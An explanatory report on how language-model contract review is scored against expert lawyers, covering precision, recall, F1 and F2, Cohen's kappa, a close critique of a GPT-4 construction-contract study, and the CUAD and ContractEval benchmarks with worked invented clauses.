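# Judging language-model contract review against expert lawyers

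## What contract review produces and how it is scored

Contract review means reading a contract on behalf of one party to find terms that are harmful to that party, missing or inconsistent. In-house lawyers and law firms do it before a client signs, and sometimes years afterwards. For example, when one company plans to buy another, the buyer's lawyers read the target's existing contracts for liabilities that could lower the price or end the deal. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce contract review. Junior staff often do the first pass, which is slow because most of a long contract is routine and the few clauses that matter can be anywhere in it.

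Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do this reading too. A user supplies a contract, and the model returns a report on the contract's risks. The usual standard for judging the report is the opinion of experienced lawyers. Researchers turn that opinion into a score in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

### From contract to report

A company that signs many similar contracts usually keeps a playbook, a list of requirements with the wording it prefers, the fallbacks it will accept and the phrasings it has found risky. Each requirement is a checkpoint, such as "payment falls due within 45 days". *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), which presents a system for checking non-disclosure agreements, describes the steps a reviewer repeats for each checkpoint. The reviewer interprets the contract's wording, works out which role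 the company has in the agreement, looks for the safeguard that the playbook requires, and decides whether the wording departs from policy.

A contract review report gives at least a verdict on each checkpoint, the clause relied on and the reason. Fuller reports also include how serious each problem is, which party bears it and how to reword the clause. Commercial tools produce similar reports. For example, Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* describes a product that marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, and shows the quoted wording beside the client's position.

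Quotations make the report traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each finding back to a clause in the supplied text that supports it. A finding is not traceable if the clause it cites does not exist or does not support it. When the finding is that a term is missing, there is nothing to quote, so a reader can confirm it only by searching the whole contract.

### Three tasks under one name

People use "contract review" for at least three tasks: finding a clause, deciding whether it meets a checkpoint, and judging how much the risk matters to this client. An invented clause from a contract for services shows how they differ:

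> 9.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim.

Anyone with the contract open can confirm whether it limits the supplier's liability and in which clause, and the answer is the same whoever the client is. *LegalHalluLens (2026)*, a work on false statements by legal AI, points out that a reader can also verify a dollar cap or an end date by comparing it directly with the text. Obligations with exceptions are harder to check. For example, a supplier might have to compensate the buyer "except as provided in Section 4.2", and only for products made before a certain date. A summary that leaves out the exception misreports the clause, even if it identifies the right one.

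Suppose that the buyer's playbook contains the checkpoint "the supplier's liability cap is at least twelve months' fees". Three months is less than twelve, so clause 9.2 fails. The verdict here is close to arithmetic, but it would be harder to reach if another clause lifted the cap for data breaches. The reviewer would then have to know whether the playbook's author had such exceptions in mind, and playbooks are often vague on points like this. For example, Malik and colleagues work through a rule against overly broad definitions of confidential information. Their first version covered two cases: written information that needs no confidentiality marking, and spoken information that needs no written confirmation. They added a third case, a clause that expressly waives marking altogether, only when they restated the rule by its purpose. A reviewer who applied the first version literally could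 have passed a contract that the company would not want.

How much the short cap matters depends on the client, so it can't be determined from clause 9.2 alone. If a buyer's payroll runs on the supplier's software, one failure could cost far more than three months' fees, while for a buyer of office plants the cap hardly matters. The supplier's lawyer would see the cap as protection and try to keep it. Even two buyers in the same position may differ if one has insurance and wants to sign this week and the other is a bank that never accepts such exposure.

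*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which presents a collection of contracts with the important clauses marked, makes a similar distinction. The lowest level of the work, "contract analysis", is finding the relevant clauses and recording what they provide. The highest level, "counseling", is advice on risk, which depends on the client's industry, business model, priorities and tolerance for risk. Checking a clause against a playbook falls somewhere between the two.

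Clients can move part of the third task into the second by writing down their preferences. In its contract task, *AppSci-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), pairs each contract with one of four policy profiles, including "risk-averse" and "vendor-standard". The profile determines which rules apply, so a term can be a violation for one client and acceptable for another, and a program can still check each verdict. Anything the profile leaves out still requires judgment.

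### Ways of fixing the right answer

An answer key, called ground truth in the literature, is the set of answers that a scorer treats as right. For the invented contract, it might read "liability cap: clause 9.2; twelve-month checkpoint: not met". Experts can build a key by marking clauses or by voting on verdicts. A researcher can also put a defect into a contract on purpose, called a planted error, and so know from the start what it is and where. A key works well for questions with a short list of acceptable answers but badly for explanations, since two lawyers can explain the same problem correctly in different words.

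A scorer can grade a model's explanation by comparing it with a reference answer, a full answer written by an expert. Nagl (2026) observes in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal writing, that a single reference answer follows only one line of reasoning. For example, a model might object to clause 9.2 because "fees paid" could be close to nothing in the first month of the contract. If the expert's answer discusses only the three-month limit, a strict scorer may mark down the model's objection even though it is sound.

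A rubric loosens this a little. It is a list of criteria, written in advance, against which the scorer checks an answer, such as whether the report identifies clause 9.2, states that the cap is three months' fees, explains the buyer's exposure and proposes a longer period. The criteria are often yes-or-no and may carry different weights. Readers can inspect the standard and see where an answer lost points. But an expert has to spend time writing the list for each task, and a good point that nobody foresaw earns nothing unless the scorer may depart from the list. Some evaluations instead apply a few broad criteria to every report. In one study of construction contracts, the experts used four.

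In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one instead of scoring them, and many such choices produce a ranking. Lawyers may find it easier to say which of two memos they would rather send to a client than to put a number on either. But the preferred answer may still be bad, and a preference alone does not show what was wrong with the other.

Paying experts to apply these methods is expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers (also called LLM-as-a-judge). It can work from a reference answer or a rubric, or choose between two answers. Nagl lists known faults of model judges: their grades vary between runs, they favour long answers, and they can follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. Researchers therefore usually test a model judge against human experts before relying on it.

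Evaluations can combine these methods. In the contract task of *AppSci-Bench*, a program compares the reported violations and the overall verdict with an answer key, while a model judge grades whether each explanation names the broken rule and is based on the document. A report with correct findings can therefore still score badly on its explanations.

### Precision, recall and the F1 score

Suppose a contract has 200 clauses, and 10 of them contain real issues according to the answer key. A model flags 12 clauses, 8 of which contain real issues. It has raised 4 false alarms and missed 2 issues.

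Precision is the share of the model's findings that are right, here 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the real issues that the model found, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. Plain accuracy, the share of all clauses labeled correctly, would be misleading. A model that flagged nothing would label 190 of the 200 clauses correctly, for an accuracy of 95 percent, but would find none of the issues. Hendrycks and colleagues choose precision and recall because the great majority of the text in a contract is irrelevant to any given question.

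The F1 score combines the two figures into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With precision at 0.67 and recall at 0.80, F1 is 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value, so a model can't get a good score if either one is poor. A model that flagged all 200 clauses would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. Its F1 would be below 0.10, whereas the ordinary average of the two figures would be 0.53.

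F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, and for a client they rarely are. A false alarm costs a lawyer a few minutes, while a missed issue may surface years later in a lawsuit. The F2 score, which Liu and colleagues report alongside F1, gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The model in the example has an F2 of 0.77. If its precision were 0.80 and its recall 0.67, F1 would not change, but F2 would drop to 0.69.

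Both scores weight all issues equally unless the scorer adds weights, so a missed liability cap counts the same as a missed error in the notice address. Errors in the answer key also affect both scores. If the model finds an issue that the experts who built the key overlooked, the scorer records a false alarm.

### How far experts agree

The trustworthiness of an answer key depends partly on expert agreement, meaning how consistently experts reach the same verdict when they judge the same material independently. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree. This percentage makes experts look more reliable than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other, as it is in most contracts.

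Suppose two lawyers each label the same 100 clauses as harmless or risky. Each calls 90 of them harmless, and their labels match on 90 of the 100.

| | Lawyer B: harmless | Lawyer B: risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: harmless | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Lawyer A: risky | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Ninety percent looks like near-consensus. But if both lawyers had handed out their labels at random, in the same proportions, they would both have said "harmless" 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both "risky" 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone gives 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for this, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

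κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, the lawyers agreed on only 5 of the 15 clauses that at least one of them called risky. Since clients pay to hear about the risky clauses, the kappa of 0.44 is arguably the fairer measure of how well these two lawyers agree.

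The thresholds for a good kappa are conventions. Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*, a page from a textbook on search engines, gives a rule of thumb that values above 0.8 are good, those from 0.67 to 0.8 are fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation. A kappa of 0.44 would be "moderate" under another common set of labels, which McHugh reproduces in a guide for clinical researchers. McHugh thinks these labels are too lenient and puts little confidence in results with a kappa under 0.60.

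Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the same two lawyers had agreed on 90 of 100 clauses but each had called 50 risky, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.80. They would have disagreed just as often as before, and only the mix of clauses would have changed. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme medical case in which raters agreed at a rate of 0.842 but kappa was 0.042, because nearly every item fell into one category. Kappa's correction for chance also assumes that raters guess, which trained lawyers mostly do not. McHugh advises calculating both percentage agreement and kappa, and reporting both seems sound for contracts too, preferably with the underlying table.

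Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For larger panels, researchers can use Fleiss' kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* as agreement averaged over all pairs of raters and then corrected for chance. Researchers can also use other statistics such as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently several sets of scores move together. These statistics all measure consistency, but experts can agree and still be wrong, for instance when they learned the same mistaken reading at the same firm.

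Disagreement between experts does not always invalidate a comparison between models. In research on search engines, according to Stanford NLP, replacing one judge's verdicts with another's can change the absolute scores considerably but usually has little effect on which system ranks higher. Researchers compare rankings using rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the same items match, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. It ignores the level of the scores, so a model judge that gives every report three points too many can still rank the reports perfectly. That error is harmless to someone choosing between five tools but serious if each report has to reach a pass mark.

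## Four criteria applied by experts: a construction-contract study

The most direct way to judge a model's contract review is to ask experienced reviewers whether it is good. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in *Construction contract risk identification based on knowledge-augmented language model*. Three of the four authors worked at Zhejiang University and one at the engineering company PowerChina Huadong. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the results don't show what current models can do. The study is still worth reading closely because it includes the criteria the experts used and enough detail on two of the cases for readers to assess the experts' judgments.

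Construction contracts are long and full of cross-references, and disputes over them are expensive. Wong and colleagues cite an industry report that puts the average dispute at $52.6 million and 15.4 months. Their test used engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contracts, under which one contractor designs the works, buys the equipment and builds everything. The customer is called the "employer", "owner" or "project company", depending on the contract.

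### How the system reviews a clause

The system handles one checkpoint at a time. The study uses two, and the first is "The Financial Closing Date shall have occurred before the Commencement Date." Financial close is when the project's funding is in place. A contractor that starts work before then may be building for an employer that cannot pay.

First, the system looks for the clauses that bear on the checkpoint. It splits the contract into sections and turns each one into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It also embeds the checkpoint and picks the five sections with the closest embeddings. This can bring together related terms from distant parts of the contract, such as a payment deadline and the definition of that payment.

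Next, the software searches a second database, which holds clauses from older contracts that experts had found risky. Each clause is stored with its checkpoint and a written review that gives a conclusion, the relevant wording and the reason. The software keeps only the entries with the same checkpoint, then picks the three whose clauses are most like the new ones. Without filtering by checkpoint first, if a new clause about who may waive certain conditions also mentioned financial close, the search would return reviews about financial close, which don't help determine who may waive.

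GPT-4 then receives the three old clauses with their reviews, summarizes the lessons from them, and applies the summary to the new clause. It chooses between "contradict", "entail" (the clause satisfies the checkpoint) and "not found". Both "contradict" and "not found" count as risks, the latter because the contract may lack a term it needs.

The system asks this question five times. It then shows GPT-4 the five answers and asks five times which is the most promising. The answer with the most votes becomes the result. Because every vote comes from the same model, the procedure removes occasional slips but not a misreading that GPT-4 makes every time.

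For comparison, Wong and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard prompt five times. The prompt contained the checkpoint, the clause and the same three options, but no past reviews.

### What the test contained

The test material was 100 clauses, 50 from each of two contracts. In the first contract 22 clauses related to the checkpoints, and in the second 7 did. The rest were included as distractions. Experts also prepared 20 pairs, each containing a clause and its review, from other contracts. A later passage on data storage gives smaller numbers, 48 clauses and 8 pairs, and the paper does not explain the difference.

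Wong and colleagues describe the system's performance as "solid" but give no overall score. They do not report how many of the 29 relevant clauses it judged correctly, or how many false alarms it raised on the other 71. They also don't report the number of experts, a grading scale, any measure of agreement between the experts, or whether the experts knew which prompt had produced an answer. A reader therefore can't calculate precision, recall or kappa from the paper. The full conversations are in an online repository, but the paper itself gives only one worked example for each checkpoint. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) later published the study in *Computers in Industry* as *Construction contract risk identification based on knowledge-augmented language models*. In the abstract, they again describe the performance as solid without giving a figure.

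### The four criteria

The experts judged each answer on its logic, complexity, accuracy and traceability. Wong and colleagues explain these criteria by asking whether the response refers to the clauses supplied (traceability), whether its logic is sound (logic) and whether it accurately identifies the point of contradiction (accuracy). None of these questions covers complexity, which the paper never defines.

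An answer can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose that a contract contains these invented clauses:

> 7.1 The Employer shall pay each invoice within 60 days of receiving it.
>
> 7.2 The Employer may withhold any sum that it disputes in good faith.

The checkpoint is "payment falls due within 45 days". A good answer would be "Not met. Clause 7.1 allows 60 days." The three answers below reach the same verdict, but each has a different fault.

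| Invented answer | Fails on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Not met. Clause 7.2 gives the employer 60 days to pay, which is more than 45." | Traceability | Clause 7.2 exists and concerns payment, but does not mention 60 days. |
| "Not met. Clause 7.1 gives the employer 60 days to pay, which is longer than a month." | Logic | A 40-day period is also longer than a month, and it would meet the checkpoint. |
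| "Not met. Clause 7.2 lets the employer withhold disputed sums, so some money may arrive after day 45." | Accuracy | The statement is true, but the answer misses the 60-day period, which applies to every invoice. |

A scorer who compared only the verdicts with an answer key would mark all three as correct. But a contractor who relied on the third might negotiate clause 7.2 out of the contract and still wait 60 days for every payment.

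Complexity is harder to illustrate because it could mean opposite things. An expert who takes it to mean depth might mark down the good answer for ignoring clause 7.2, while one who takes it to mean needless difficulty would find the same answer close to perfect. Their scores would differ even if they had the same opinion of the answer.

*Q&A system for international construction contracts driven by large language model* (Fu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by writing out its criteria for judging answers about standard construction contracts. Comprehensiveness includes covering all the pertinent clauses, and conciseness is a separate criterion. GPT-4 with access to a structured database of contract terms beat plain GPT-4 on conciseness 96 percent of the time, but on comprehensiveness only 32 percent of the time. A single score for complexity could have hidden this trade-off.

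### What traceability requires

To check traceability fully, the reader has to confirm that the cited clause exists in the contract under review, that the report describes it accurately, and that it supports the verdict once its conditions and exceptions are taken into account. This takes more than looking up the clause, even though traceability looks like the easiest criterion to check.

If the experts take their question literally, whether the response refers to the supplied clauses covers only the first part. The invented answer that cites clause 7.2 for the 60-day period would pass. Its mistake is arguably more dangerous than a made-up clause number, because a reader who sees that clause 7.2 is real and deals with payment may look no further. A reader who looks for clause 7.9 and finds nothing will distrust the report.

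The system's design adds two risks. First, GPT-4 reads clauses from other contracts alongside the new one, so it could attribute a term from an old contract to the contract under review. An expert who had read only the answer would not notice. Second, GPT-4 sees only five clauses, so "not found" means that none of those five contains the term. If the search ranks the right clause sixth, GPT-4 will wrongly report the term as missing, and an expert who checks the answer against the same five clauses will agree. An "entail" result can also be wrong, because a clause that the search did not return may override the one that satisfies the checkpoint.

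A finding can also be traceable but too vague to use. *Development of an Automated Construction Contract Review Framework Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that links each conclusion to a section of a standard contract or of an expert commentary. In one case, the source set damages for delay at 0.1 percent a day, up to 10 percent of the contract price, but the system's answer mentioned only "financial penalties for delays". In another, the answer left out the notice periods and documents that the source listed as required for an insurance claim. A reader could trace either answer to its source and find nothing false in it, but a contractor who relied on the second could lose an insurance claim.

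For these reasons, it helps to score traceability separately. Fu and colleagues instead combine evidence and logical reasoning in one criterion, interpretability. If an answer with sound reasoning and a wrong citation gets a middling interpretability score, a reader can't tell from the score whether to fix the reasoning or the citation.

### Financial close: risk preference inside a label

The first published example concerns the checkpoint on financial close. The clause defines the Commencement Date as the date on which a list of conditions, the first of which is financial close, has been "satisfied or waived". The employer may waive financial close if the contractor has already received the second scheduled payment as a down payment.

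With the standard prompt, GPT-4 answered "entail", because financial close is one of the conditions for commencement. The experts answered "contradict", because the employer can waive the condition, so work could start before the funding is in place. With the past reviews in its prompt, GPT-4 gave the same answer and reason as the experts.

Wong and colleagues concede that the first answer is reasonable for a general model with no specific risk preferences. In their view, the risk depends on how much weight the reviewer gives to the "or" in "satisfied or waived". The checkpoint does not mention waivers, so two contractors can agree completely about what the clause says and still give different verdicts. A cautious contractor may take the checkpoint to mean that nobody can waive financial close, while another may be happy to start work once the second payment has arrived.

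The label "contradict" therefore combines a fact with a preference. Anyone can check in the contract that the employer can waive financial close, but refusing to accept that risk, even with a down payment in hand, is this particular contractor's preference. A model that has not been given the preference can lose marks for failing to guess it.

Still, the concession is probably too generous to GPT-4. Its explanation is that financial close is on the list and so is clearly meant to come first, which leaves out the employer's right of waiver. If the explanation had included the waiver and an argument that the down payment made it acceptable, the dispute would have been purely about preference. As it stands, an expert could mark the explanation down on logic whatever the contractor's attitude to risk.

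The three options also fit this clause badly. The employer may or may not use the waiver, so the clause neither guarantees that financial close comes first nor rules it out. "Not guaranteed" would describe this better than "contradict", but it was not an option.

In a conference paper published the next year by three of the same authors, an expert label again depends on more than the contract's wording. *A Knowledge Graph Modeling Approach for Augmenting Language Model-Based Contract Risk Identification* (Zheng, Tang and Su, 2024) discusses a clause that gives a supplier 25 percent of the price in advance. Before paying, the employer must receive a performance bond and an advance payment guarantee, which protect it if the supplier fails to deliver or to repay the advance. The expert review was "No risk", mainly because 25 percent is generous compared with the usual 10 percent and because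 such securities are common practice.

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, classified the same clause as a risk, citing the cost of the securities and the effect on cash flow when the employer recovers the advance from later payments. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a hallucination, a statement without foundation, but the clause does require both securities and does recover the advance from later payments. The disagreement is mostly over whether ordinary burdens count as risks, and a small supplier that struggles to get a bank guarantee might say they do. The expert also remarked that the contract should state what happens if the employer pays the advance late. The 2023 study's scheme could have counted a missing term like this as a risk.

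When the model received extracts from a database of standard contract terms, it changed its answer to "No risk", which Zheng and colleagues report as agreeing with the expert. Its reasons only partly matched the expert's. It noted that the securities were standard and the 15-day payment period was close to the standard 14 days, but it did not mention the size of the advance, the expert's first point. A score based only on verdicts would miss this difference.

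### Mutual agreement: a label against the literal text

Under the second checkpoint in the 2023 study, conditions precedent (things that must happen before an obligation begins) "should only be waived by mutual agreement" of the project company (here the owner) and the contractor. In the clause under review, seven conditions must be satisfied or waived before the owner can tell the contractor to proceed with the works. The owner alone may waive three, the contractor alone may waive two, and both must agree to waive the other two.

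The clause fails the checkpoint if read literally, because the checkpoint allows waiver "only" by mutual agreement and the clause lets one party waive five of the seven conditions without asking the other. GPT-4 gave this answer for the same reason with the standard prompt, but the experts answered "entail".

Wong and colleagues explain that each party can waive alone only the conditions that protect its own interests, so a one-sided waiver does not harm the other party. This makes commercial sense, because if the owner is entitled to see a certificate before work starts and decides it can do without it, the contractor has little reason to object. But the experts have in effect replaced the checkpoint with a different one, that neither party may waive a condition that protects the other. To apply this new checkpoint, readers need to know whom each condition protects. The published example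 quotes only the beginning of the first condition, a requirement that the owner receive signed certificates, so readers cannot check the other four one-sided waivers.

When given the past reviews, GPT-4 also answered "entail", but its explanation is confused. It first claims that the division of waiver rights matches the requirement of mutual agreement, which is untrue of five conditions. It then adds the experts' argument that a party may, on its own, waive a condition that concerns only itself. An expert who applied the criterion of logic strictly should have accepted the answer and marked down the explanation. The paper does not show what mark the explanation received.

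With the standard prompt, GPT-4 misinterpreted the checkpoint, which the prompt did not explain. Wong and colleagues say it misinterpreted the clause, but the clause is quite clear about who may waive what.

The table compares the verdicts on both examples. "Not met" stands for "contradict".

| | Financial close first | Waiver only by mutual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | Not met | Not met |
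| Experts | Not met | Met |
| GPT-4, standard prompt | Met | Not met |
| GPT-4, with past reviews | Not met | Met |

GPT-4 matches the experts' labels on both examples when the prompt includes the past reviews, and on neither when it doesn't. Graded against the literal reading, it gets one of the two right with either prompt, so the new method's advantage here depends on which answer key is used. Two selected examples are far too few to show which prompt is better.

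The experts were strict about the first checkpoint and lenient about the second. Both labels make sense from the contractor's side, because the employer's power to waive financial close threatens the contractor's payment, while the second clause leaves the contractor in control of its own protections. A company could write its playbook so that the first checkpoint bars the employer from waiving financial close and the second bars either party from waiving a condition that protects the other. Malik and colleagues made a similar fix when they restated their confidentiality rule in terms of its purpose. Clearer checkpoints would have brought the literal reading much closer to the experts' reading and made the test of the standard prompt fairer.

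### Correctness or imitation

The system shows GPT-4 how experts reviewed similar clauses and tells it to follow their logic strictly. Experts then judge the result. A high score means that the model has applied the experts' approach to a new clause, which is what a company wants if it trusts its reviewers and needs more of the same work. The score is much weaker evidence that the approach is right. If the past reviews contained a misreading, a model that copied it would score higher than one that corrected it.

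Some details in the paper suggest that imitation played a large part. Wong and colleagues print a sample review on the financial-close checkpoint, about a different clause that the employer could waive. Its conclusion is that it is "not definitively ascertainable" that financial close will come first. In its answer on the published example, GPT-4 follows the same steps in the same order and concludes that this is "not definite". Wong and colleagues do not say whether the sample review was among the three in the prompt.

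Wong and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a single review of a less similar clause. That review dealt with a contract that left out the requirement for financial close, with no mention of a waiver, and GPT-4 then missed the risk in the published example. GPT-4 did not learn from one review to look for every way in which work might start too early. It seems to have needed an example with nearly the same problem. The authors describe the model as mimicking experts' thinking and deny that it understands contracts as people do.

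Comparing the two prompts can't settle the matter, because they differ in several ways. The new method adds past reviews, a summary step and a vote, and the reviews both demonstrate how to reason about a clause and reveal the company's preferences. To help separate these two effects, the study could have tested a third prompt that added one sentence to the standard one, saying that any right to waive financial close is unacceptable. If GPT-4 had then found the contradiction, that would have indicated that the reviews mainly supplied a missing instruction.

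Researchers could test for imitation more directly by planting a mistake in the reviews they give the model. A model that reasons from the contract should sometimes reject the mistake, while one that imitates the reviews will repeat it. It would also help if experts who did not write the reviews judged the answers. The paper does not say whether the same people wrote the reviews and judged the answers.

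### Proposed replacements for expert judgment

Wong and colleagues considered expert feedback an unsatisfactory measure of reviews written by language models. They wrote that no comprehensive metric existed for these reviews because the standards people apply in practice are too diverse and complex. They wanted an automated evaluation that would be faster and less affected by experts' bias, and they proposed three ways to build one. Later work on construction contracts has tried versions of all three.

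One proposal was to compare a model's findings with inferences from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked statements such as "contractor submits program". Zheng and colleagues built a nested version, in which one fact can be attached to another. For example, it can record that the project manager must accept a proposal within two weeks of the contractor making it. A program could compare this fact with a contract and detect a period of three weeks instead of two, but it could not determine whether the extra week matters to the client.

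Zheng and colleagues used the graph to give the model information and had human experts grade its answers. Their published example shows a danger of using a graph as an answer key. In one of the retrieved facts, the employer submits the advance payment guarantee, whereas in the clause the employer receives it. The model's verdict still matched the expert's, but a program that graded answers against this fact would have penalized correct ones.

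A larger follow-up appeared in 2025. According to Newcastle University's *News & Events*, it covered 143 clauses and six categories of risk, and compared GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 under three conditions: the clause alone, ordinary retrieval of similar clauses, and the graph. The graph method did significantly better than the other two. During four rounds of review, the authors had to add data and tests. The study was a broader test than the two worked examples of 2023, but it again used the graph to help the model answer.

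Another proposal was to have several language models check each answer against set criteria and send faulty answers back for revision. This is a form of model judge, and later legal evaluations have developed the idea by checking answers point by point. Its weakness is that different models can make the same mistake. *Automated Construction Contract Review* (2025) gives an example from the FIDIC Red Book, a widely used standard contract. A party that wants relief for events beyond its control must give notice within 14 days. Experienced construction professionals understand that a party that misses this deadline loses its right to relief, because a later sub-clause makes the relief depend on the notice. Three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all answered that the deadline had no such effect. A panel of these three would probably have approved the wrong answer unanimously.

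*Development of an Automated Construction Contract Review Framework Using Large Language Model* also reports a test in which an evaluation toolkit called RAGAS scored the system's answers to 320 questions on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness, meaning how well an answer reflects its sources, averaged 0.893, compared with 0.602 for a basic retrieval system. Correctness averaged 0.750. Faithfulness and correctness measure different things, so the gap between them has no exact meaning, but it is consistent with the cases in which the system found the right source but left out figures or conditions. The paper concludes that RAGAS cannot fully capture the nuanced judgments of professional contract analysis and that human experts still need to evaluate the answers.

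The last proposal was to build benchmark datasets, which other legal fields already had. In *Benchmarking international construction contract knowledge of large language models*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide one with 1,131 questions and use it to test 14 models. The models did relatively well on relevance, professionalism and clarity, but had significant shortcomings in accuracy, completeness and referencing. Someone who reads a report quickly could miss these shortcomings, because they are harder to see than the strengths. Adding examples to the prompt, the main technique in the 2023 study, had an inconsistent effect on accuracy.

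The benchmark of Xia and colleagues tests models' general knowledge of international construction contracts, not their ability to review a particular client's contract, where a single "or" in a definition can decide whether work starts before the money is available. Clause benchmarks such as CUAD come closer to that task because models must find the relevant wording in real contracts.

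## Clauses marked by trained annotators: CUAD and ContractEval

In the construction study, experts judged the model's answers, so testing another model would mean paying for more expert time. Experts can instead read the contracts first and mark the clauses that matter. A program can then compare any model's answers with those marks at almost no cost. The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) provides such marks, and several later tests reuse them.

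### How the annotators built the key

CUAD contains 510 contracts of 25 types, including franchise, supply and licensing agreements, that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They run from a few pages to more than a hundred. The Atticus Project, a nonprofit organization of legal experts, created the dataset with machine-learning researchers. The annotators looked for 41 types of clause. Some state basic facts, such as the parties and the governing law. Others restrict what a company may do, such as exclusivity clauses, or could cost it money, such as minimum purchase clauses. The annotators marked 13,101 passages, which cover about 10 percent of an average contract, or 0.25 percent for any one type of clause.

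Law students marked the clauses after 70 to 100 hours of training designed by experienced lawyers, following more than 100 pages of written rules. After reading a contract, they ran keyword searches for clauses they had missed. They then checked lists of the marked clauses, one type at a time, for mistakes, and experienced attorneys reviewed the lists with them. Finally, the AI in eBrevia, the contract-review software the students used, listed clauses that it had identified but the students had not marked. Attorneys and students added the correct ones and repeated this check until nearly all the suggestions were wrong.

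Hendrycks and colleagues report that three additional annotators verified each mark. They value the work at more than $2 million, assuming that lawyers charging $500 an hour read each of the 9,283 pages four times, at 5 to 10 minutes per page. That comes to $1.5 million at 5 minutes and $3.1 million at 10. Law students did much of the reading, so the estimate reflects lawyers' rates rather than what anyone paid. At $2 million, each marked passage is worth about $150.

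The checking should make the marks consistent, but it doesn't show how often experts agree. The attorneys and students settled doubtful cases by discussion, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how often the annotators disagreed before those discussions. The answer key may also be incomplete, because any clause that both the students and eBrevia missed would have stayed unmarked.

*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for legal language models, left CUAD out, partly because CUAD's annotations seemed to need revisiting. Under "Parties", for example, some annotations contain only a company's name, while others contain a whole phrase about what the contract will call the companies, so a model has no basis for predicting which form the answer key uses.

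### ContractEval's questions and rules

ContractEval, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2025, uses the 102 contracts in CUAD's test set. The model receives a whole contract and a question about one clause type, such as "On what date is the contract effective?" It must copy the relevant sentences word for word or reply "no related clause".

Liu and colleagues report 4,128 questions, but one question for each of 41 clause types in each of 102 contracts makes 4,182. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, also finds 4,182 in the published test file, so the printed figure may have two digits swapped. Tekin counts 2,938 questions (about 70 percent) for which the contract has no marked clause and 1,244 for which it has at least one.

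ContractEval puts each answer into one of four groups:

- **True positive:** the contract has a marked clause, and the answer contains all of the marked text.
- **False negative:** the contract has a marked clause, but the answer leaves out part of it, quotes something else or denies that it exists.
- **False positive:** the contract has no marked clause, but the answer quotes something.
- **True negative:** the contract has no marked clause, and the model says so.

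With TP, FP and FN for the number of answers in the first three groups, the formulas for F1 and F2 become:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + FP + 4 × FN)

In F2, a false negative therefore weighs four times as much as a false positive. True negatives do not appear in either formula.

Two more measures use only the questions that have a marked clause. The first is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that the answer and the mark have in common, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

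J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of words in the answer and B is the set of words in the mark. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no words. It falls when an answer leaves out marked words or adds unmarked ones.

The second is the false-denial rate, the share of questions with a related clause to which the model replies "no related clause". Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of "laziness". Their definition could also mean a share of all the questions, but that would make one model's rate of 0.306 impossible, because only 30 percent of the questions have a related clause.

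### One clause under each rule

The invented liability clause from the start of this report can serve as an example:

> 9.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim.

Suppose the annotators marked this sentence, without its number, under "Cap on Liability". It has 17 distinct words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The table shows how ContractEval would score six possible answers.

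| Invented answer | Result for F1 and F2 | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The complete sentence | True positive | 1.00 |
| The sentence plus "Neither party is liable for loss of profit." | True positive | 17/25 = 0.68 |
| The sentence without "before the claim" | False negative | 15/17 = 0.88 |
| The whole contract | True positive | Close to 0 |
| A clause about delivery dates | False negative | Low |
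| "No related clause" | False negative and false denial | 0 |

Full-span matching requires an answer to contain all of the marked text. This makes sense for contracts, where the last few words of a clause can change its meaning. Without "before the claim", for example, a reader would not know which three months count. But an answer also fails if it leaves out marked text that doesn't matter, such as a stray page number. This is presumably why the prompt tells models to copy page numbers and odd spacing exactly.

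Extra text, however, does not lower F1 or F2 as long as the contract has a marked clause. A program that returned the whole contract in answer to every question would have perfect recall, because the whole contract contains every marked clause, and it would raise 2,938 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.459, higher than that of 9 of the 19 models in ContractEval. Its F2 would be 0.679, slightly higher than the best model's 0.678. Only the Jaccard overlap would show that the program is useless.

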